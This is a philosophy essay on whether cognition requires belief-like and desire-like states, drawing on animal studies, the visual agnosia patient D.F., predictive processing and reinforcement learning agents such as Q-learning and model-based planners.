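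In *How to ascribe beliefs to animals*, Starzak and Newen note that people describe one another's beliefs from outside all the time. In an example they take from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, little Davy comes home crying from his first day at school, and his mother tells his father that Davy thinks the new Mexican teacher is too strict. Davy has no idea that his teacher is Mexican, but the sentence still explains why he is crying. If our descriptions of each other's beliefs are approximate, an approximate description of a dog's belief may be good enough to explain what he does.

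The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock questions the assumption that there must be an exact description of what the dog believes. Philosophers call beliefs and desires "propositional attitudes", which suggests that believing something means standing in a relation to a proposition. If so, there must be one particular proposition that the dog believes, and Davidson can fairly ask which it is. Glock, in his own *Animal Minds*, considers the term misguided. He argues against "lingualism", the view that the concepts of belief, desire and intention rule out having them without a public language.

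A stone can weigh three kilograms without being related to the number three in the way it is related to the ground underneath it. We use the number to say how heavy the stone is. In the same way, we could be using "the cat went up the oak" to say how the dog takes things to be, and several other sentences might do about as well.

If Glock is right, Davidson can't refute the claim that the dog has beliefs just by asking exactly which proposition it believes. But this doesn't show that the dog believes anything, because McCarthy could use our sentences to attribute beliefs to his thermostat too. We still need to know what makes such a description true of the dog and not of the thermostat.

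### Acting for a reason

John McDowell, a philosopher influenced by both Davidson and Wittgenstein, thinks that belief requires the ability to respond to reasons *as such*. A deer that runs from a wolf responds to danger, which is a good reason to run, but she can't ask whether the danger is a good enough reason. McDowell thinks that only creatures with concepts can do this, and that people get these concepts by learning a language. Malcolm's dog can't ask whether last seeing the cat near the oak is a good reason to think that it went up the oak, so by this standard he doesn't believe that it did.

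Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, thinks that such requirements overintellectualise the mind. She argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without being able to think about them as reasons. Two conditions have to hold:

- What the animal does depends on how its perceptions and intentions combine. The same perception can lead to different actions when it is after something else, and the same intention can lead to different actions when it perceives something else.
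- It can make mistakes. It can try to get something, fail, and try again in another way.

Neither condition requires the animal to apply an ability to every subject. An animal might handle information flexibly when dealing with members of its group but not with food. Hurley calls these limited areas of flexibility "islands of practical rationality". Vervet monkeys may be an example. Starzak and Newen report that vervets can use what they know about social relations in many ways, whereas seeing an eagle, a snake or a leopard is closely tied to one kind of escape.

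Hurley's conditions show what else we would need to know about Malcolm's dog. If the dog barks at the nearest tree whenever he loses sight of a cat, and keeps barking whatever happens next, the barking may be little more than an automatic reaction. If he catches the cat's scent from the maple and moves there, or stops barking and waits out of sight, he is probably trying different ways to get the same cat. Malcolm's story ends before we can tell which kind of behavior this is.

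Her reply to McDowell is convincing about action. But she applies her conditions mainly to perceptions and intentions, and grants, at least for the sake of argument, that reasons for *belief* require concepts. So the dog could have his own reason for going to the oak without having a belief in McDowell's sense.

### Four criteria

Starzak and Newen, who work at Ruhr University Bochum, tried to say what would count as evidence of belief in an animal that can't tell us anything. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *What it means when animals have beliefs* (2020) lists their four criteria:

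1. The animal has information about the world.
2. It can use this information flexibly, so that the same information leads to different behaviour when it combines with different motivations. For example, an animal that knows there is food available can eat it or hide it.
3. The information has internal structure, which means that the animal can process parts of it separately.
4. The animal can recombine these parts in new ways, and the result leads to flexible behaviour.

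In the paper itself, they also require the animal to take in new information, connect it with what it already knows about the same object or kind of situation, and revise what it has stored when the evidence changes.

They give the piping plover, a small shorebird, as an example of an animal that acts cleverly on information without having much of a belief. When a predator walks towards its nest, the plover pretends to have a broken wing. The predator follows what looks like an easy meal, and once it is far enough from the nest, the plover flies off. Plovers also learn that particular people who have come close to the nest without attacking are harmless. But what a plover learns about intruders near the nest seems to affect only when it performs this display.

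One of their main positive examples is a study of rats in an eight-armed maze. The rats learned that if they found ordinary food in a particular arm in the morning, they would find chocolate in another arm at midday.

| Criterion | Plover near its nest | Rat in the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Information about the world | It learns which intruders are dangerous. | It learns which food will be where, and when. |
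| Different uses for different motivations | It seems to use the information only for the display. | The task doesn't show this, because the rat is only looking for food. |
| Internal structure | The display gives no clear evidence of it. | The rat seems to register the kind of food, the place and the time separately. |
| New combinations | The display gives no clear evidence of them. | It can learn new rules about food, place and time, and learn to ignore some arms. |

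Starzak and Newen think the rat has a simple belief that there will be chocolate in that arm at midday. Their case is slightly weaker than they suggest, because a rat that only ever uses the information to find food hasn't met the second criterion in the maze. Rats can meet it elsewhere, though, since other rats work less for a food once they have come to dislike it. It would be better to test the same information in both ways. Experiments with scrub jays come closer to this, since the birds eat food when hungry, store it when not, and later move it if another bird watched them store it.

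The criteria also partly answer Stich. An experimenter can find out that an animal uses information flexibly before she can say exactly what the information is. Starzak and Newen argue that this order is necessary, because we can ask *what* an animal believes only once we have reason to think that it believes something.

They don't expect a sharp line between animals that have beliefs and animals that don't. The more things an animal can do with a piece of information, the more belief-like its state is, and the same animal may do better with some kinds of information than with others. Carruthers disagrees because he thinks belief states must be fully separate from motivation. Davidson also allows for borderline cases, but says the difference between having some beliefs and having none is dramatic. This is hard to reconcile with how children develop. A child's beliefs about trees and cats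 presumably build up over several years, with no obvious point at which she has enough of them to count as having beliefs at all.

To apply the criteria to Malcolm's dog, we would have to see whether the dog could use the same information about the cat for another purpose. If he avoided the oak on a day when the cat had just scratched his nose, that would be good evidence that he could.

### If Davidson is right

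Suppose these replies fail and Davidson is right that the dog believes nothing. He still allows that a creature without beliefs can discriminate colours, tastes, sounds and shapes. It can learn, in the sense of changing its behaviour in ways that keep it alive or get it more food, and it can generalise by reacting to new things as it has learned to react to similar ones.

These abilities clearly meet Neisser's and Shettleworth's definitions of cognition. If belief requires language, then the dog, the scrub jay and the rat are cognitive without having any beliefs, so cognition doesn't require belief.

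Denying that dogs are cognitive would avoid this conclusion, but Davidson's argument applies to human infants too, and he says that neither a week-old baby nor a snail is a rational creature. Psychologists have found that babies who can't yet talk keep track of objects they can no longer see. If cognition requires belief and belief requires language, these psychologists have not been studying cognition, and very few of them would accept that.

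However, Davidson means something much more demanding by "belief" than a belief-like state as defined here. The dog could have a belief-like state without knowing that trees need water and without any concept of belief. Davidson could accept this and refuse to call the state a belief. So his arguments, even if they succeed, don't show that a creature can be cognitive without belief-like states. To show that, we need a creature that lacks these states too, such as the cricket that sings or keeps quiet, if Carruthers is right about how the cricket does it.

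## A patient whose hand is guided by shapes she cannot identify

Studying adult humans can show whether all of a person's cognition involves her beliefs. Some of the best evidence comes from a woman known as D.F., whose hand adjusts to the shapes of objects even though she can't say what those shapes are. Such evidence can't show whether a creature could be cognitive without any beliefs or desires, because adult humans have both if anything does.

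In 1988 carbon monoxide poisoning damaged both sides of D.F.'s brain, mainly in an area that people need for recognising shapes. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports that she still sees colour, brightness and texture normally but has trouble telling shapes and orientations apart, a condition called visual form agnosia. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions* reports that she can't recognise objects or faces by sight but can walk through a cluttered room and pick things up.

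### Posting a card

David Milner, Melvyn Goodale and their colleagues placed an upright disc with a large slot in front of D.F. and set the slot at different angles. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* reports that her attempts to describe or indicate the angle had little or no relation to the real one. But when they asked her to put her hand or a card through the slot, she did so without difficulty. Her hand began turning the right way as soon as it left the starting position, so she wasn't just correcting herself after bumping into the disc.

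In *A Neurological Dissociation Between Perceiving Objects and Grasping Them*, Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991) tested whether D.F. could see the angle of the slot and only had trouble reporting it. They asked her to keep her arm still and turn the card to match the slot. She couldn't do it, though she could post the same card accurately. Healthy subjects found both tasks easy.

They also used flat rectangular blocks that all had the same area but ranged from 5 by 5 centimetres to 10 by 2.5. D.F. couldn't reliably tell whether two blocks were the same shape. When she tried to show a block's width with her finger and thumb, the gap was unrelated to the width. But when she reached to pick up a block, she opened her finger and thumb wider for wider blocks before touching them, much as two healthy subjects did.

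| Task | What D.F. did |
|---|---|
| Describe or indicate the slot's angle | Her answers had little or no relation to the angle. |
| Turn a card to match the slot without reaching | She could not match it. |
| Post the card through the slot | She turned it correctly on the way. |
| Show a block's width with finger and thumb | The gap was unrelated to the width. |
| Pick the block up | Her grip opened according to the width. |
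| Reach for the block two seconds after it disappeared | Her grip no longer varied with the width. |

Goodale and Milner attributed these results to two pathways that start in the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. The ventral stream runs to the temporal lobe and produces the visual experience that people can report. The dorsal stream runs to the parietal lobe and guides movement. D.F.'s injury mostly affected the ventral stream. People with damage to the parietal lobe can have roughly the opposite problem, called optic ataxia. One such patient could tell irregular shapes apart by sight but chose poor places to grip them, whereas D.F. gripped them well but couldn't tell them apart.

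### The dispute over touch

The psychologist Thomas Schenk pointed out that D.F. feels the size of a block each time she picks it up, but not when she only judges its width. *A Common Representation of Spatial Features Drives Action and Perception* treats this as a serious problem for comparisons between grasping solid objects and reporting their size. In 2012 Schenk used a mirror to make objects appear where there was nothing to touch, and D.F.'s grip no longer varied with their size. Perhaps she had been using touch to make up for poor vision.

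Goodale and Milner's group tested this with another mirror arrangement. The width of the object D.F. saw changed from trial to trial, but the object she touched behind the mirror was always the same width, so touch couldn't help her adjust to what she saw. Her grip still followed the visible width about as closely as healthy people's grips do. In *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014) conclude from this and other studies that she relies on touch no more than anyone else does.

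D.F.'s grip may have failed when there was nothing to touch because she was miming a grasp, which probably depends more on the visual experience she lacks. Whitwell, Ganel and colleagues (2015), in *Real-time vision, tactile cues, and visual form agnosia*, found that healthy people also move differently when they have nothing to touch, as if they were miming. In another test, D.F. pretended to grasp a copy of a block 7.5 centimetres to one side of the real one. Her fingers touched the table but never the block, and her grip was quite normal. So she seems to need to touch something at the end of the movement, but not to feel how wide the block is.

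This is a good answer to Schenk, but it doesn't show that D.F.'s visual control of movement is intact. Hesse and Schenk (2013) report in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery* that she reaches and grasps poorly when objects are off to the side. Either some movements need the ventral stream, or the smaller damage in her parietal lobe causes the difficulty. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale favour the second explanation, and found a modest weakness in her grasping even under normal conditions. The two pathways may therefore work together more than the simplest version of the theory implies. For our purposes, it is enough that shape guides D.F.'s hand far better than her judgments.

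### States below the level of belief

In 1978, Stich described states of roughly this kind and called them subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. When someone looks at a tree, for example, her visual system registers small differences between the images in her two eyes. This helps her form a belief about how far away the tree is, but she has no beliefs about the differences themselves.

Stich thought such states differ from beliefs in two ways. People can usually become aware of what they believe, and they can combine one belief with almost any other to draw a conclusion. He illustrated the second difference with a linguist who thinks no rule of grammar has a certain feature, although her own brain uses a rule with that feature whenever she speaks. If she believed that this was a rule of her language, she could infer that her theory was false. But a rule that merely operates in her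 brain doesn't help her draw this inference, so she may go on defending the theory.

We could give D.F. a similar test by telling her that a prize is in the left-hand box if the slot leans left and in the right-hand box if it leans right. Her brain registers the slant well enough to turn her wrist, but she would presumably have to guess which box to open. She could avoid guessing by posting the card and noticing the angle of her hand, but then her belief would come from observing her hand. Stich's states of early vision at least lead to beliefs about the things we see, whereas the states that guide D.F.'s hand seem to give her hardly any beliefs about shape.

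D.F.'s inability to report the slot's angle doesn't rule out an *unconscious* belief about it, because the definition of a belief-like state used here doesn't require consciousness. Her inability to use the information for another purpose, even one as similar as holding the card at the same angle, matters more. She also can't keep information about a block's width for two seconds and then use it. The information can guide either her bare hand or a card, so it isn't tied to a single movement, but it seems to serve only the action she is performing at the time.

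The state that guides her hand is still plausibly a representation. Carruthers (2025), in *Introduction and Background Assumptions*, requires that a further process use a representation's information in a way that suits what the information is about. D.F.'s visual system meets this condition, because the slot's angle determines how she turns her wrist. The state can also be wrong, as it was when her hand opened to fit an object reflected in a mirror and the object behind the mirror was narrower. It might be one of Millikan's states that both describe and direct.

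D.F. is also an awkward case for Dennett. We would predict how she will post the card by treating her as believing that the slot leans left, but we would predict her answers by treating her as having no idea which way it leans. Dennett could say that there is no definite fact about what she believes when the intentional stance gives conflicting results. Realists can explain the case more simply by saying that one part of her brain has information that her beliefs lack.

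### Cognitive processes and cognitive creatures

D.F.'s case is a good reason to reject the claim that every cognitive *process* involves belief-like states about whatever the process deals with. Cognitive scientists study how vision guides grasping, and this processing clearly falls under Neisser's definition. For D.F. to open her hand by the right amount, her brain has to work out the width of a block from an image whose size also depends on how far away the block is. It would be odd to deny that this is cognition just because it leads to a grip rather than a belief.

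But D.F. wouldn't post the card if she didn't believe there was a slot and want to do what the experimenters asked. Her beliefs and desires explain why she posts the card, though not how she gets it to fit. Someone could therefore fall back on the weaker claim that a process is cognitive only if it serves a creature that has beliefs and desires. D.F. isn't a counterexample to this claim, because she has both.

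For the same reason, her case does not directly show whether every cognitive *creature* has belief-like states. Even if this processing is cognitive in D.F., it might not be cognitive in an animal that could do nothing else, because whether something is cognitive might depend on the larger system it belongs to. Similarly, kicking a ball between two posts scores a goal during a match but not during the warm-up. To challenge the claim about creatures, we need a plausible description of a cognitive creature that lacks belief-like states, desire-like states, or both.

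### Preferences without beliefs

Spurrett's *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* describes animals with something like desires but nothing like beliefs. He uses "preference" to mean a state that ranks an animal's available actions according to what the animal currently detects in its surroundings and its own body.

Suppose a thirsty animal is standing by a pool. Drinking has a value of 8, eating 2 and hiding 1, so the animal drinks. When a shadow passes overhead, the value of hiding rises to 20, and the animal hides. It doesn't need stored information about where pools are or what casts shadows.

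Spurrett thinks such rankings would be useful because animals use the same body parts for many things. An animal with one limb for walking, another for scratching and so on would be large and would rarely use most of its parts. A dog uses its legs for both and can't do both at once, so something has to settle which it does. A fixed order of priority could do this, but comparing the value of the options would usually work better. There is evidence that brains make such comparisons for eye movements. In areas that help select where an animal looks next, neural activity both predicts the choice and varies with the value the animal has learned to expect from each target.

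He also points to computer programs that learn from reward which actions to take, without storing any model of their surroundings. These programs show that preferences can be useful without beliefs. Beliefs would be much less useful without some way to rank actions, because natural selection can favour a record of the world only if it affects what an animal does.

One objection is that the animal must already have beliefs about its thirst and the shadow. Spurrett replies that the animal only discriminates between conditions that are present. A belief-like state should remain available after its cause has gone, and without that requirement, almost anything that senses its surroundings would have beliefs. This seems right, and it fits the distinction between belief-like states and mere sensing. Sea slugs may be real examples, since they can learn from reward but researchers have found no sign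 that they act on stored information about how things are.

Spurrett says he is describing only how preferences *could* have come first. Beliefs and desires might instead have developed together from Millikan's describing-and-directing states. But an animal with many such states would still need to choose between them when they prompted incompatible movements, and preferences would help with that too.

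The preferences Spurrett describes are less clearly desires. They attach values to *actions*, whereas a desire-like state sets an *outcome* for the animal to achieve. An animal that has stored only a high value for pressing a lever will keep pressing it for food it has come to dislike, much as rats do out of habit. Spurrett calls these states "proto-desires", which seems fair. On Schroeder's theory, which ties desire to reward-based learning, they might be desires in the full sense. Either way, Spurrett has shown that we shouldn't assume belief and desire must arise together. If his animals are cognitive, a creature can be cognitive without having belief-like states.

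### Predictions in place of desires

Predictive processing, an influential theory of the brain, might explain action without desires. It holds that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will register and tries to reduce the difference between its predictions and what they do register. It can do this by revising a prediction or by changing the world to fit it. For example, to raise an arm, the brain predicts the sensations of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until those sensations occur. If all action works like this, one kind of state both describes the world and moves us to change it.

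Hardly anything would surprise people in a dark room, so why don't they all go and sit in one? One answer is that the brain also makes optimistic predictions, such as that the stomach will be full. Someone in a dark room gets hungry, and the mismatch between the prediction and her hunger grows until she leaves to find food. This answer works only if hunger doesn't change the prediction. If her brain started to predict an empty stomach, the mismatch would disappear and she would have no reason to move.

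Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, use an argument from the philosopher Colin Klein to show what is wrong with this. A woman whose brain predicts that she drinks water when thirsty should drop that prediction if she learns that the tap water is contaminated, but not just because she has been thirsty for a long time. So the prediction has to resist some evidence and give way to other evidence, and it would need an enormous number of built-in exceptions to do this. The explanation is much simpler if she has separate desires, because she can stop wanting tap water and keep her other beliefs as they are.

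A newer version of the theory, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues introduced in 2015, explains choice better. The agent compares possible courses of action and favours those with the lowest score on a quantity called expected free energy. One way to write it is:

expected free energy = expected ambiguity + risk

Actions that should reduce the agent's uncertainty have lower expected ambiguity, and actions that should lead to its preferred outcomes have lower risk. An agent that prefers the taste of coffee, for example, will give pouring a cup a better score than leaving the pot alone.

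Friston and colleagues describe preferred outcomes as a kind of prior belief, so this version also seems to do without desires. Junker and colleagues argue that this is misleading. In these models, a "belief" is just a set of probabilities, and it can function as either a belief or a desire. The models store the probabilities that describe how the world works separately from those that describe what the agent prefers. An agent that prefers red can explore a place, find only blue there and come to expect blue, while still preferring red. It therefore has distinct states that function as beliefs and desires.

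One proposal would reunite the two by having the agent learn its preferences the same way it learns about the world. Junker and colleagues imagine such an agent in an Italian village with one restaurant. It orders at random, happens to get spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and concludes that it must like spaghetti. In simulations of the proposal, agents that ran into obstacles more often than they reached their goal came to prefer the obstacles.

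They argue that predictive processing can have a single kind of state or a complete explanation of action, but not both. This is convincing for people, who often expect one thing and want another. It is less convincing for a simple organism whose needs never change, which might manage with a few stubborn predictions. But those predictions wouldn't change when the evidence was against them, so it is doubtful that they would be belief-like. We could equally describe a thermostat as stubbornly predicting that the room will be 20 degrees.

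### Carruthers on the common-sense model

In his 2025 book, *Explaining our Actions*, Carruthers criticises the belief-desire model that he had applied to bees in 2004. He now thinks that the model leaves out much of what people do and misdescribes many of the states involved. But he still thinks that beliefs and desires are real and that animals have them.

| Claim in the common-sense model | Carruthers's view in 2025 |
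|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires are real internal states that cause action. | He accepts this, and rejects Dennett's view that they are only patterns in behaviour. |
| People act mostly on beliefs and desires. | He rejects this, because much human action is habitual, skilled, very fast or a direct effect of emotion. |
| Deliberate decisions draw on beliefs and desires and produce intentions. | He broadly accepts this, but thinks pleasure and displeasure play a much larger part. |
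| Desires can be satisfied or frustrated, but not correct or incorrect. | He rejects this, because he thinks a desire represents something as good to some degree. |
| Whatever someone has made up her mind about is a belief. | He thinks it is often an intention to reason and act as if the thing were true. |

In *Illusions of Intentionality*, Carruthers (2025) uses tennis to show how easily people attribute decisions to themselves. A ball served at 125 miles an hour reaches the receiver in about half a second, too soon for him to consciously choose a stroke. Yet he will readily explain afterwards that he saw it coming to his backhand and decided to hit it across the court. A hiker who turns and runs from a bear may likewise say that she wanted to get to safety, although fear had already produced an urge to run.

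Carruthers also puts the fine movements of everyday actions in this group, because the dorsal stream guides them. Most people watching D.F. post the card would say that she saw how the slot was tilted and turned the card to match. Only the matching task shows that this explanation is false.

In *Belief and Knowledge*, Carruthers still recognises at least two kinds of belief: memories of particular events and memories of general facts. But he says that some judgements, such as a juror's verdict, are often not beliefs. When a juror decides that the defendant is guilty, she may be committing herself to treating his guilt as settled, which is more like an intention. Excluding such verdicts still allows animals to have many beliefs, since few animals make up their minds by weighing evidence as a juror does.

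He discusses a spider crossing the floor to reach the darkness under a bed in the book's opening chapter. He suggests that philosophers set such cases aside partly because they are reluctant to attribute even simple practical reasoning to spiders and other animals, and he calls this reluctance a mistake. So he has changed his account of what beliefs and desires are, but still thinks simple animals can act on them.

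His new account makes the claim about bees harder to establish in one respect. If a desire represents something as good, a bee must do more than reliably fly towards nectar. Something in her must also represent the nectar's value and affect her choices. His warning about tennis players also applies to bees, because an observer can easily mistake a fast, well-tuned routine for a decision.

But his 2004 argument relied on bees using the same record in several ways, not on how purposeful they look. The visual information that guides D.F.'s hand can't be used in as many ways, and it is gone within seconds.

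## Agents trained by reinforcement learning

A programmer can list everything a simple computer program stores and change one item at a time, whereas nobody can read off what a bee has stored about the nectar. Programs that learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards, are good to compare with animals because psychologists and neuroscientists already use the same methods to model how people and rats learn what to do.

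At each step, the program receives a description of its situation, called the state, and produces one of its available outputs, called an action. It then receives a number, called the reward, and a new state, which depends on the old state and the action. A chess program might get 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. Training should produce a rule for choosing actions that maximizes total reward, so it has to identify which of the many unrewarded moves helped the program win.

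One widely used method, Q-learning, stores a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action *a* in each state *s*. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains that this value estimates how much reward will follow in total, and not just straight away. After each action, the program adjusts the value like this:

new *Q*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*R* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

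*R* is the reward just received, and *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state. The learning rate *α* sets how much each experience changes a stored value, and the discount factor *γ* makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose *α* is 0.1, *γ* is 0.9 and all values start at zero. The agent steps from a corridor into a room, earning nothing, then presses a lever there and earns 10. The value of pressing rises to 1. The next time the agent steps into the room, the value of stepping rises to 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, although stepping has never earned anything. After many trips, the value of pressing approaches 10 and the value of stepping approaches 9. In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues combined this method with a neural network that played Atari video games at a human level, using the pixels on the screen as the state and the score as the reward.

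### Stored values and forward search

Q-learning is model-free, meaning the agent stores how good it is to press the lever but nothing about what pressing produces. A model-based agent learns which state each action is likely to lead to and uses this to predict the results of its actions before choosing one.

Butlin's example of a model-based method is R-Max, which keeps two tables. One records the new state to expect after each action, and the other records the reward to expect in each state. Before acting, the program works through every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, adds up the reward it predicts for each, and takes the first action of the best sequence. This can take a lot of computing. With four actions and a search five steps deep, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 sequences to compare, while a Q-learning agent compares only four stored numbers.

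Suppose an agent of each kind has learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar water. The pellet lever is worth 10 and the sugar lever 6. Each press ends a trial, so there is no later reward to consider. Then the pellets become worthless.

For the model-free agent, the reward for pressing the pellet lever is now 0, so with a learning rate of 0.1 each press reduces the stored value by a tenth:

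| Presses of the pellet lever since the change | Stored value of pressing it | Lever the agent presses next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Pellet |
| 1 | 9 | Pellet |
| 2 | 8.1 | Pellet |
| 3 | 7.3 | Pellet |
| 4 | 6.6 | Pellet |
| 5 | 5.9 | Sugar |

An agent that always chooses the lever with the higher value presses the pellet lever five more times before it switches, because five presses lower that lever's value from 10 to 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.9, which is below the sugar lever's 6. A model-based agent that has recorded that the pellets are worthless compares 0 with 6 and presses the sugar lever at once.

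The model-based agent switches only if its record of what pellets are worth has changed, for instance because it received pellets away from the lever. Otherwise it presses the pellet lever too, much like the thirsty rats that had never drunk sugar solution while thirsty.

Experimenters test rats without delivering any food, so a comparison group is essential. An unrewarded press lowers the model-free agent's stored value by a tenth whether the missing pellet would have been worthless or delicious, so the agent would give up the pellet lever after five presses in both cases. Someone who saw only the agent whose food had been devalued might conclude that it had responded to that change. Only a model-based agent would behave differently from its comparison group on the first press.

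"Model-free" describes how an agent learns, and a large neural network that learns this way may still end up making predictions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The researchers found patterns in the network that predicted the long-term effects of the agent's actions, and so amounted to plans. When they altered these patterns, the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. So we can't tell whether an agent plans just from how it was trained.

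### What could count as belief and desire

The model-free agent's stored values combine how things are with how good they are. A value of 6 could come from a drink worth 6 that arrives after every press, or from a drink worth 12 that arrives after every other press. The agent stores only the 6, so it can't revise its estimate of the drink while keeping what it has learned about the lever. The value both describes and directs, like the states that Millikan thought were more basic than belief and desire. It also closely resembles one of Spurrett's preferences, since it ranks actions rather than outcomes.

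In the model-based agent, the table of what each action leads to is belief-like. Its entries can be wrong, and the agent can use them to pursue any goal. If an engineer changes only the value of the pellets, the agent can use its old record of the levers to get something else. The table of rewards is the closest thing to a desire, because it puts a value on outcomes and guides the agent's choice of action only in combination with the other table. Both tables also contain the element *pellets*, which is the kind of structure Carruthers requires. A very small program can therefore have a belief-desire architecture, and we can be more confident that it does than that the bee does.

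One could object that the reward table contains only beliefs, because its entries estimate how much reward each state will bring, and those estimates can be wrong. On the traditional view of direction of fit, the real desire would then be for reward itself, and it would lie in the procedure that picks the highest total. Carruthers's recent view fits the reward table better, because it allows a desire to be incorrect about how good something is. On both views, one part of the program determines which outcomes the agent works for, and a separate part determines how it gets them.

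### Butlin on what makes an agent

Computer scientists call all these programs "agents", but they might not mean much by it. Butlin argues that the word suits systems that learn by reinforcement, but not systems trained by supervised learning, which uses examples labelled with the right answers.

He starts by arguing that Dretske's learning condition is too weak. AlexNet, an image classifier, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. After each guess during training, it received the correct label and an algorithm adjusted its connections. Some pattern inside it came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's condition just as the blue jay does, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything.

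Butlin thinks the difference lies in what the training responds to. AlexNet's answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next, and the feedback simply gives the right answer. In reinforcement learning, the agent's actions affect what it faces later, and it does well only if it learns to reach states where more reward is available. He concludes that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce some of its outputs through a process that is sensitive to what they bring about over a series of interactions. This gives clear answers in some less obvious cases:

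| System | Is it an agent for Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program that plans with a model its programmer supplied | No | It has learned nothing. |
| A program that learns which of several slot machines pays best | Not usually | Its choices don't change the situation it faces next. |
| A program that learns by reinforcement and then stops learning | Yes | Its past learning still explains what it does. |
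| A copy of that program's behaviour, produced by supervised learning | No | Its training was not sensitive to what its outputs brought about. |

The last two rows are the most contentious. The original and the copy could in principle have exactly the same connections, so that no future experiment could tell them apart, yet Butlin accepts that only the original would be an agent. He compares an agent's goals to the functions of bodily organs, which many philosophers of biology think depend on what natural selection favoured in the past. This is a reasonable way to classify systems by why they behave as they do, but it doesn't bear on whether they have belief-like or desire-like states as defined here, because those definitions concern what a state does now.

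Butlin also says his account of goals is not meant to distinguish goal-directed behaviour from habit. The model-free agent that keeps pressing for worthless pellets is an agent on his account, although it fails the devaluation test. So if he is right, a system can be an agent without separate beliefs and desires.

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) allows for several forms of agency. He argues that artificial reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search forward through a model can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons.

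The two levers make this second claim fairly plausible. The model-based agent presses the sugar lever because pellets are worthless and that lever produces something better. Its calculation uses both facts, and changing either can change what it does. We can explain why the model-free agent presses the pellet lever only by citing a number and the history behind it. McDowell would deny that even the model-based agent acts for reasons, because it can't ask whether its reasons are good ones, but the same objection applies to rats.

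Other accounts require less than forward search. *Instrumental Robots* applies conditions from the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who require states that depict the environment, states that specify how it should be, and a capacity to intervene when the two don't match. The paper concludes that even AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go, probably meets these conditions. It stresses that they are easy to satisfy, and a thermostat comes close to doing so. The conditions don't require a system to be able to use its information for more than one goal, and AlphaGo Zero has learned nothing about a position except how to win from it.

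### Whether reward is what the agent wants

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts the "reward hypothesis" among the dogmas that have shaped the field. The hypothesis holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the maximization of a reward signal. This may seem to imply that a reinforcement learning agent wants reward.

The model-free agent shows why this doesn't follow. Once the pellets are worthless, pressing their lever brings no reward, but the agent presses it five more times. The reward signal adjusts the stored values after each action, and the stored values select the next action. Engineers often stop the learning once a program is good enough, and the program then keeps playing just as well without a reward signal. An absent signal can't be the desire that explains what the program does, so reward in such a program is better understood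 as a cause of training.

The same problem comes up for animals. In a talk on what reward corresponds to in natural agents, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands. Reward has to be simple enough to be an innate signal that drives learning, but it should also be what the agent is ultimately trying to achieve. A sweet taste could plausibly be such a signal, but it isn't what a person is trying to achieve by working for years to buy a house.

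Some trained agents may pursue reward. A contributor to the online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* argues that even model-free agents can do so through meta-learning, in which training produces a network that itself learns during a task. Suppose a network trains on thousands of pairs of levers whose rewards change each time, and receives its latest reward as an input. It would do best by keeping track of which lever has just produced a reward. Information about reward would then guide its choices even after its connections were fixed. That would be some evidence of a desire for reward, though the network might be using reward only as a clue to something else.

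Schroeder's theory of desire offers the best case for a closer connection. According to a review of his book *Three Faces of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he treats motivation as an effect of a reward signal in the brain that can occur without pleasure. He thinks a creature wants roughly what it treats as a reward. He could therefore say that the model-free agent stops wanting pellets as soon as they bring no reward, and that the five extra presses are a habit. This is consistent, but it ties desire to what drives learning, whereas a desire-like state, as defined here, has to help select what the agent does now.

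### Goals that shape how an agent describes the world

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer specifies the possible states and then attaches rewards to them, so description comes before evaluation. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that both arise together from the agent's goal. They draw on Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher of about the seventh century, who thought we group various objects as cups because we could drink from any of them.

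Amir and colleagues define an experience as a sequence of actions and observations, and a goal as a ranking of possible patterns of experience. Patterns ranked equally belong to the same "telic state". For example, a woman who only wants to get to the park can treat all six routes there as the same. If she also wants coffee, she has to separate the routes that pass her favourite café from those that don't. This distinction describes the routes, but she draws it only because she wants coffee.

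If all of an agent's representations worked like this, it would have no beliefs that were independent of its desires. But to sort the routes by whether they pass the café, the woman needs information about where it is, and she presumably had that information before she wanted coffee. The theory assumes that the agent has a fixed model of its environment and does not address how the agent acquires it. An agent can use the same model to reach the park, get coffee or avoid someone who works at the café, so the model still fits the definition of a belief-like state.

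The proposal is more convincing as an account of what an agent pays attention to. Someone crossing a road needs to represent the pedestrian signal, while someone hailing a taxi needs to represent which taxis are free. An agent that stored only what mattered to its present goal would lack belief-like states. We could detect this by changing the goal. For example, a rat of this kind that had explored a maze while hungry would not know where the water was when it became thirsty.

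### Programs with labelled beliefs and desires

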